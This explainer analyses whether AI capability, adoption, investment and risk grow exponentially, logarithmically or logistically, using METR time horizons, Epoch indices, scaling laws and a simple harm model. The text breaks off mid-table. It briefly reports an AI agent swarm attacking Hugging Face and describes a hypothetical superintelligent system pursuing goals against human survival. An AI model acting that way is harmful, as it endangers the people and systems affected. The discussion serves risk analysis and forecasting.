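# Is AI risk compounding? Growth curves for AI capability, adoption and investment

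## What it means for capability, adoption or risk to compound

A quantity compounds when it grows by a constant percentage in each period, as savings do when the interest stays in the account. Some researchers, company executives and officials argue that the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI), its use by firms and people, and investment in building it are all compounding. They add that the risks are also growing, too fast for ordinary risk assessment to keep up. Some critics say that progress is only logarithmic in the resources spent on it, or that it will follow an S-curve and flatten. Others accept AI's test scores but say that real work changes far more slowly.

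"Exponential" needs its exact meaning here, rather than the "very fast" it often means in everyday speech, because much of the disagreement is about which of five curves the measurements follow. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the measured quantity is the one people worry about.

### Five curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period: $y = a + bt$. Someone who puts £100 a month into a drawer has £1,200 more after one year and £2,400 more after two.

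A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each period. Its value at time $t$ is $y = a \cdot 2^{t/D}$, where $a$ is the starting value and $D$ the doubling time. The standard example is bacteria with unlimited food. *E. coli* at its fastest divides about twice an hour, so one cell becomes 4 after an hour, 16 after two hours and nearly 17 million after twelve. The increase gets larger, even though the cells have not changed, because it is proportional to the number of cells already there.

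Under superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so the doubling time shrinks. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, $y = a/(t_0 - t)$, which reaches infinity at the date $t_0$. For example, a workshop whose machines build faster machines might take five years to double its output, then two and a half years to double it again, then fifteen months, and the formula would put infinite output at year ten. Real output can't be infinite, so a hyperbola that fits past data must stop fitting at some point before $t_0$.

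Logistic growth has a ceiling $L$:

$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)}}$$

In a closed dish, the same bacteria multiply at the rate $k$ while food is plentiful, and the curve looks exponential. As the population grows, its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling $L$ already used up. The curve is steepest at the midpoint $t_m$, when the population is half of $L$, and then levels off.

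A logarithmic curve usually relates an output to an input rather than to time: $y = a + b \log_2 x$. Each doubling of the input $x$ adds the same amount $b$ to the output. A student with logarithmic returns to revision scores 50 marks after 10 hours, 55 after 20, 60 after 40 and 65 after 80. If the student doubles the total hours every month, the marks rise by five a month. Logarithmic returns can therefore produce steady progress for as long as the input keeps doubling, so for AI the practical question is how long money, chips and electricity can keep doubling.

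Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Linear growth keeps rising but becomes less steep, superexponential growth bends upwards, and logistic growth starts out straight and then levels off. Logarithmic returns appear as a straight line when the input is on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the output is on an ordinary vertical axis.

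### Why early data hardly separate them

The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same start, the same early growth rate and a ceiling of 100. The equation for the logistic curve is $y = 100/(1 + 99 \cdot 2^{-t})$. The last column shows the same curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
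|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the exponential stands at 8 and the lower logistic at about 7.5, a difference that a ten per cent measurement error would hide. After seven years the values are 128 and about 56, and the difference is obvious. But the lower logistic passes its midpoint at around year 6.6, so an observer who waits for an unmistakable bend will recognise the ceiling only after half the growth has happened. The ceilings of the two logistic curves differ tenfold, yet their values at year three differ by only about six per cent, so data from before the bend are very little help in estimating the ceiling.

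### From doubling times to yearly factors

A quantity that doubles every $D$ months grows by a factor of $2^{12/D}$ a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, 8 for four months and about 10 for 3.6 months. The differences widen quickly. Over three years, the same doubling times multiply the quantity by about 35, by 512 and by about 1,000.

Forecasts are therefore sensitive to small errors in $D$. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that its main measure doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That is growth by a factor of 6.9 a year, with a range of 4.8 to 10.7. Rounding also affects the result, since METR describes its longer-run doubling time of 196 days as seven months, which lowers the yearly factor from 3.6 to 3.3.

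### The measures of capability

METR's main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They timed professionals on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the shortest taking seconds and the longest many hours. They then ran each AI system on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

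$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $p$ is the system's chance of completing it, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 0.8, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the gap is fivefold, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of twelve-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20% of five-hour tasks.

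This logistic curve is a function of task length, not time, so it does not imply a ceiling on progress. METR derives the growth trend in a separate step, by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, stresses that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR therefore found the exponential pattern in the data rather than building it into the method.

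The notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* address several common misreadings of the unit. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long the system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people without prior context, who are closer to a new hire than to somebody who knows the project. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The "50%" in a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every task. On tasks of ninety minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

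The estimates are also rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. That range is far wider than the gap of about seven per cent between the exponential and the lower logistic at year three. METR says it does not fit a logistic trend over time because it sees no slowing and because fits to the left-hand side of the curve alone produce wildly different ceilings. But *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and forecasts a plateau in the near future.

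The second measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them into one score per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

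$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties together. This puts even models that share no benchmarks on the same scale.

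The zero point of that scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That is a rise of 15%, but if 100 were subtracted from every score, which would be equally valid, the same rise would be 67%. Percentage growth in the ECI therefore has no meaning. We can only ask whether the index climbs in a straight line or bends upwards.

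The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score. They estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, which looks linear on their scale but corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. The word "exponential" can also mean different things on different charts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so an exponential in its comparison would be double-exponential growth in hours, much faster than METR's trend.

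Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale shows the true shape of capability growth, because no measure of AI works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. For example, Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. The jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. A claim that capability is compounding is best read as a claim that a particular measure of capability is compounding.

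### The measures of use and money

The adoption rate is the share of firms or people that report using AI under a stated survey question. Asking about use "in the last two weeks" and asking about use "ever" can give very different shares on the same day. An adoption rate cannot compound for long because it cannot exceed 100%. A share of 20% can double only twice, so adoption must follow some kind of S-curve, though its ceiling and speed are uncertain. The amount of use per user has no such limit.

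A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. A growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year. If monthly revenue grows steadily and doubles over a year, the run rate at the end is about 35% higher than the revenue of the past twelve months. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips, so it measures an input. If returns are logarithmic, capex that doubles every year produces a constant yearly gain in capability.

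### From capability to risk

Risk has more parts than any of these measures. In a simple model, the expected harm in a year is the product of four factors:

$$\text{harm} = H \times E \times (1 - S) \times V$$

$H$ is the hazard, the rate at which dangerous events arise for each person or system within reach. $E$ is the exposure, the number of people, systems and decisions within reach. $S$ is the share of dangerous events that safeguards stop, and $V$ is the severity, the average damage from an event that gets through.

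Suppose that in one year the hazard doubles, exposure grows by half and severity stays the same. If safeguards stop 90% of events both before and after, harm triples. If they improve from 90% to 98%, the share of events that get through falls from 10% to 2%, and harm drops by 40% despite the growth in hazard and exposure. If they slip to 80%, harm rises sixfold. The factors also influence one another. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards their systems need, so a rise in capability can lead to a rise in $S$.

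The hazard also doesn't have to grow in step with capability. If a harmful act requires a 40-hour task, and the chance of success follows the fitted curve above, with its fivefold gap between the two horizons, then doubling the time horizon from one hour to two raises that chance from about 4% to 7%. Doubling it from 30 hours to 60 raises the chance from 44% to 59%. Both are doublings, but the second adds about five times as much danger. Well beyond 40 hours, further doublings add less and less, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

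In a conventional risk assessment, a company or public body lists what could go wrong and estimates the probability and severity of each harm, largely from past losses and expert judgement. It then ranks the risks, often on a grid of probability against severity, and decides which to accept, reduce, insure against or avoid. It repeats the exercise at set intervals, commonly every year. The average loss over the past five years is a sensible guide to the next year if losses hold steady, but it is too low if they keep doubling. Yearly losses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, for example, average 6.2, while the next value on the trend is 32.

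## The case that AI risk compounds faster than it can be assessed

A yearly assessment that relies on past losses will lag behind anything that keeps doubling. The people who think AI risk now behaves this way argue roughly as follows:

1. The capability of the best AI systems grows exponentially.
2. Rising use and spending put more people, systems and decisions within reach of those systems.
3. AI helps to build better AI, so the growth may itself speed up.
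4. Assessors and lawmakers work in slow, fixed cycles and learn mainly from past losses.
5. So the part of the risk that nobody has assessed keeps growing.

Few of them state all five steps, and they differ most over the third.

### Who holds which premise

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to endorsing the whole argument. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate committee that the drivers of AI progress compound with one another, and that lawmakers should therefore aim at where the technology would be in two or three years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he based the first premise on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to build it. He thinks these laws predict an exponential rise in general cognitive ability and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. However, they predict growth over time only while developers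 keep adding computing power.

Amodei has also become more definite about the third premise. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. By September he was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He wants companies to slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up.

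*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, is more guarded. The signatories see "a real risk" that automated AI research will push capability beyond anyone's understanding or control. They ask the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. They do not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Some went further in personal comments. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that the pace of progress is already accelerating, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that safety work would fall behind models that arrive every couple of weeks. OpenAI's official reply, in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

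David Dalrymple, a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public research funder, holds the first and fourth premises. He expected AI to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). Briefly's *World may not have time' to prepare for AI safety risks* quotes his fear that there may not be enough time to get ahead on safety. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI took a similar view in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), calling on companies to coordinate until safety work has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

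The fourth premise has an older name, the pacing problem. The World Economic Forum's *Complex risks in the changing world* (2024), written by a council of experts, defines it as the inability of governance to keep up with the exponential growth of AI models. The paper also forecasts that models will behave in ways nobody could predict from experience, which corresponds to the part of the premise about past losses. Its example of slow governance is the European Union's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the largest training run had taken 341 million petaflops of computation (a petaflop here is a million billion arithmetic operations). By early 2024 the largest known run had taken 90 billion, about 264 times as much, and the paper says the factor could pass 1,000 by the time the Act takes effect in 2026.

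The council called this a 1,000-fold increase in "complexity", but its figures are for computation, which is an input. A law that forbids a certain use of AI does not weaken in proportion to the computation developers use to train models. Still, the example does show how much can change while legislators work on one text.

The second premise, that use is spreading, gets the least attention. Most supporters of the argument take it for granted and seldom work out how it affects the total hazard. That total is the hazard from each system multiplied by the number of systems, so the two growth rates add. If both quantities double every year, the total doubles every six months.

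### Measured premises and assumed ones

The first two premises are empirical if their proponents name a measure. The third is empirical too, but the people best placed to observe it work for the companies concerned. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share offering when Amodei published his September essay. Calling one's own product dangerously powerful is also a kind of advertisement. But the same people are asking for limits on their own work, and the warnings come from rival firms. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

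The fourth premise is partly true. Laws do take years, which anyone can check from the dates. Much insurance and corporate risk management does rely mainly on past losses, but this is less true of AI developers, who test models for dangers that have not yet caused any loss.

The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that safeguards improve more slowly than hazard and exposure grow. Suppose the product of hazard and exposure quadruples every year. Harm still holds steady if the share of dangerous events that get past the safeguards falls by three-quarters each year, from 10% to 2.5% and then to about 0.6%. That would be demanding, but the first four premises don't rule it out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. His case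 for slowing down assumes that safeguards can catch up given enough time.

His most specific warning is that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July attack did minimal economic damage. Even if it had cost $10 million, damage would have to grow ten-thousandfold to reach $100 billion, while capability that doubles every four months grows only eightfold in a year. The forecast therefore assumes a threshold rather than smooth compounding, a level of skill beyond which an attack that would previously have died out spreads everywhere. Such a threshold may well exist, but we can't locate it from a growth curve for capability.

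### Faster than Moore's law

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, sustainability researchers O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quantify the first premise. Their main thesis is that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce dangerous AI. They compare AI's doubling times with Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

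Moore's law is growth by a factor of 1.4 a year. The computing power used to train the leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, a factor of 4 to 5.3 a year. The difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. The smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halved in size every three months, so after a year it was a sixteenth as large.

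All three trends outpace Moore's law, but Moore's law describes only what fits on one chip, whereas training computation also rises when a company buys more chips or runs them for longer. If chips had improved only at the rate of Moore's law, more chips and longer runs would have had to multiply training computation by about three to four each year. So a good part of the gap probably reflects spending.

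The trend in model size cannot last either. At that pace, a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) would shrink to about 6,000 parameters within six years.

### Five thousand times GPT-4

O'Neill and colleagues extend the seven-month doubling trend to 2030, which gives AI systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. The first figure is consistent with the trend. A 5,000-fold increase takes about 12.3 doublings, or 86 months, which is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2030.

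The second figure fits the seven-month doubling trend less closely. Together, the two figures imply that GPT-5 was 25 times as capable as GPT-4, but doubling every seven months over the 29 months between their releases would give a factor of about 18. A gap like this is to be expected when individual models lie a little off the fitted line.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. O'Neill and colleagues use task lengths at 80% success. For task lengths at 50% success, METR's longer-run doubling time of 196 days gives growth by a factor of about 10,000 over the same 86 months, and its doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 gives a factor of about a million.

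Under the extrapolation, the time horizon, meaning the length of task AI completes 80% of the time, grows 5,000-fold. If it starts at one minute, it ends at 83 hours, or about two working weeks. O'Neill and colleagues treat this as a 5,000-fold increase in capability, which we can check using METR's success curve. The table assumes that the 50% horizon is always five times the 80% horizon.

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success at the start | Chance after 5,000-fold growth | Ratio |
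|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% | nearly 100% | 1.05 |
| 40 hours | 0.5% | 88% | about 180 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 0.02% | 21% | about 1,200 |

On short tasks the system barely improves, because it had little left to gain. The ratio rises with the length of the task, but under these assumptions it never exceeds about 1,500. On the capability score of Ho and colleagues, where a 7.6-fold rise in the horizon corresponds to 0.55 units, the same progress would add about 2.3 units to the score rather than multiply it.

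"5,000 times more capable" therefore refers only to task length. For someone assessing risk, the multiplier matters less than the change from a system that almost never finishes a week's work to one that finishes it seven times in eight, which is a different kind of tool. This change also depends on the trend holding outside the test suite, which O'Neill and colleagues say remains to be seen.

### How far AI moves between reviews

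We can also quantify the fourth premise. If reviews come every $T$ months instead of every twelve, the growth factor between reviews is $2^{T/D}$ instead of $2^{12/D}$.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 24 months (Moore's law) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 3 months | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8 |
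| 5 years | 5.7 | 380 | about 33,000 |

Yearly reviews work tolerably well for something that follows Moore's law, but something with a seven-month doubling time more than triples between them. With quarterly reviews, it grows by about a third each time. The shortest interval in the table would mean reviewing almost every release, if new models arrive every couple of weeks, as Carroll says. Assessors would then see growth of only 5% to 8% between reviews, but they would have to complete 26 reviews a year.

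The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the fifth step. If reviews are yearly, the doubling time is seven months, and the level at the first review is 1, then the level just before the second review is 3.3, of which 2.3 is unassessed. Just before the third review it is 10.8, of which 7.5 is unassessed. The unassessed amount more than triples every year, but it is always 70% of the total. This share stays constant as long as the doubling time and the interval between reviews are fixed.

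The unassessed share grows only if the doubling time shrinks or reviews slow down. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the share rises from 70% to 87.5%. So anyone who claims that assessment is falling *further* behind, not just that it is behind, can't rely on ordinary exponential growth alone and needs the third premise.

By the time a two-month review is published, the quantity it measures will have grown by 22% since the review began if it doubles every seven months, or by 41% if it doubles every four.

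Checks at release miss a model's spread afterward and its use inside the company beforehand. Amodei's November proposals address internal use. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If the frontier doubles every seven months, it advances by about 5% in 14 days and by 22% to 34% in 60 to 90. A wait that bound every developer would lengthen the doubling time, which frequent reviews cannot do.

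### Harms that interact

So far "compounding" has meant growth over time. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) instead uses it for harms that make one another worse. She writes about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers.

What she calls the decisive hypothesis is that such a catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, for example when a system far more intelligent than people pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens the systems that societies depend on, such as democratic institutions, markets and social trust. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, causing an irreversible collapse.

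When one risk makes another more likely, the chance of both happening can rise even if AI systems become no more capable. Suppose a wave of AI-generated disinformation and a failure of the payments system each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 1%. If the disinformation raises the chance of a payments failure to 50%, say by starting a bank run, the chance of both is 5%. O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar interaction, a loop in which AI misinformation weakens institutions, which then oversee AI safety less well.

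Assessing risk from past losses fails under both hypotheses. A decisive catastrophe has no past losses to count, so an assessor who looks only at losses will put the risk at zero, however often they review it. Accumulating harms do leave a record, but an assessor who scores each one separately will see moderate problems and miss the links between them.

The accumulative hypothesis does not depend on exponential growth in capability, because AI systems already in use could continue to weaken institutions even if progress stopped tomorrow. It does require that damage occur faster than societies repair it, and that there be a threshold beyond which they cannot recover. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating such thresholds to other work. She shows how ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe, but does not estimate how fast they are accumulating.

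## The case that progress is logarithmic or will level off

The accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes can occur without more capable AI, but the broader argument that AI risk is compounding depends on AI becoming more capable, and many critics doubt that capability will keep multiplying. Some say that capability grows only logarithmically with resources, and that resources can't keep growing at the present pace. Others think progress has already begun to level off.

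### Steady gains from multiplied inputs

The logarithmic view starts from the same scaling laws that Amodei cites for the exponential view. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, published an influential set of these laws in 2020. They measured a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that the loss fell smoothly as they added computing power, data or parameters.

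Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, looked at how much they had to add. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took a million times as much computing power. The law behind this is

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the computing power. To halve $L$, a developer must double $C$ twenty times, and twenty doublings make about a million. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the laws in 2022, in a study better known as Chinchilla, and on Ord's reading the returns in their data diminish even faster.

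The jumps in capability that users noticed also required many times more computation. Training GPT-3 took about 70 times as much as training GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

To see how fast capability can grow under returns like these, suppose that capability $K$ is logarithmic in resources $R$, and that resources grow exponentially at the rate $g$:

$$K = a + b\ln R, \qquad R = R_0 e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = (a + b\ln R_0) + bg\,t$$

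Capability then rises linearly, by $bg$ a year. The rate $g$ is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so if training computation grows fivefold a year, $g$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. The table uses a hypothetical test on which every tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points.

| Yearly growth in computation | Points gained per year |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7.0 |
| 2.24-fold | 3.5 |
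| 1.4-fold (Moore's law alone) | 1.5 |
| none | 0 |

If yearly growth in the largest training runs dropped from a factor of 5 to its square root, 2.24, progress from this source would be half as fast. Companies could still be more than doubling the size of those runs every year, at record expense. If the runs stayed the same size, progress from this source would stop.

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the leading companies may manage fivefold growth in training computation for only another one or two years, by giving training a larger share of the computing power they already have. After that, growth has to slow because larger expansions take longer to complete, and Epoch AI expects AI progress to slow as a result.

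### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon $Y$ as

$$\log Y = \alpha + \gamma \log A + \gamma \log C$$

where $C$ is training computation and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. This is the logarithmic law again, but with the logarithm of the horizon on the left, so exponential growth in the inputs makes the horizon itself grow exponentially. Ord and Amodei could therefore agree on every measurement and still use different words for the shape. In both versions, the pace depends on how fast the inputs grow.

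Whitfill and colleagues also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that computing power limits those experiments more than researchers' time does. Under these assumptions, slower growth in computing power also slows progress in algorithms. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, and its doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

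They checked the first part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in size. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Correcting for how well each model's size was balanced against its training data improved the fit to 95%. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

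They then used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% success, the milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. However, the model excludes by assumption the case that most worries Amodei, in which AI takes over the research and new ideas no longer depend on growth in computing power.

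### Why Ord expects slowing from 2027

Companies can turn computing power into capability in three ways. They can pre-train a model on more text. They can apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Or they can let the finished model think for longer before it answers.

Ord thinks the cheap gains from reinforcement learning are nearly over. They were cheap because companies began with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated that the industry was about one tenfold increase short of that point, and that companies could afford roughly one more after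 it. Longer thinking, by contrast, raises the cost of every answer a company sells.

He therefore expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and only a little in 2026. He guesses that adding computing power will matter about half as much as it did, though he says someone may find a new way to use it. He also warns that METR's horizons might keep rising during the slowdown, because they don't account for the increased cost of each answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason, though it estimated current growth at tenfold a year.

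*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that resources would keep growing even if investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, and better hardware contributes another factor of 1.4. Together they multiply effective computation (raw computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

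That would still be a slowdown, and the identity above gives its size. Ord's essay puts the past growth of effective computation at twelvefold a year. Since $\ln 4.2 / \ln 12$ is 0.58, progress would continue at a little over half its old speed, which is not far from Ord's own guess.

Much therefore depends on whether algorithms would keep improving threefold a year while computation grew more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes independent of scale contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year. By the same calculation, progress would fall to about a sixth of its old speed if the scale-dependent gains stopped entirely. That is a pessimistic limit, because hardware would still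 allow some growth in scale, and other measures of efficiency give much faster gains.

The newest evidence suggests that progress is not slowing. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. A law based only on computing power therefore cannot explain the speedup, and something else must have made the research more efficient.

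METR also found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. But it has no confidence in that finding, and it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Ord's forecast covers 2027 and later, so it remains untested.

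### Cheaper at a given level, dearer at the frontier

If returns to computation diminish, the cost should show up in prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions; problems modelled on AIME, an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to fix.

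The price of achieving a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. The estimates were 5.3-fold for science, 11.7-fold for mathematics and 4.7-fold for software. The software estimate is based on so few models that its 90% interval, 0.7 to 32, includes the possibility that the price did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

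Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much.

They then estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost, measuring scores in logits (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). On GPQA Diamond, the models that offered the best value at their release gained 1.30 logits a year, but only 0.68 at constant cost, so about half of the progress went along with higher spending. The reduction was smaller on the other benchmarks, about 15% in mathematics and 19% in software. On GPQA Diamond, it disappeared when they looked only at the seven models that had set new records. The estimate that half of progress comes from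 higher spending is therefore fair for one benchmark and one way of choosing the models, but too high for AI in general.

METR compared the returns on spending for AI agents and for people, and found that the agents' returns fell as the budget grew but rose from one generation of models to the next. The test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, was to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. People needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, but they were better value than people only up to a budget that ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no real gain, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 managed about 1% and 1.5%.

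The falling price of a given AI capability may matter as much for risk as advances at the frontier. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, conservatively estimates that the cost of running a given AI workload will keep falling at least fourfold a year, even if growth in investment fades. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The study leaves open whether frontier capability will grow linearly or exponentially. But even if it stopped at today's level, abilities that only a few organisations can now afford would still spread to many more people. In the simple model of harm, exposure would keep rising after the frontier levelled off.

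### Small gains per step, much longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that diminishing returns on short tests can go together with exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI completes. A machine that makes one mistake in 200 steps would score almost the same on a test of single steps as one that makes one mistake in 100, but it would be much more likely to finish a 130-step job without a mistake.

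Let $p$ be the chance of getting a single step right. If every step has the same chance and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. Setting this to one half and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
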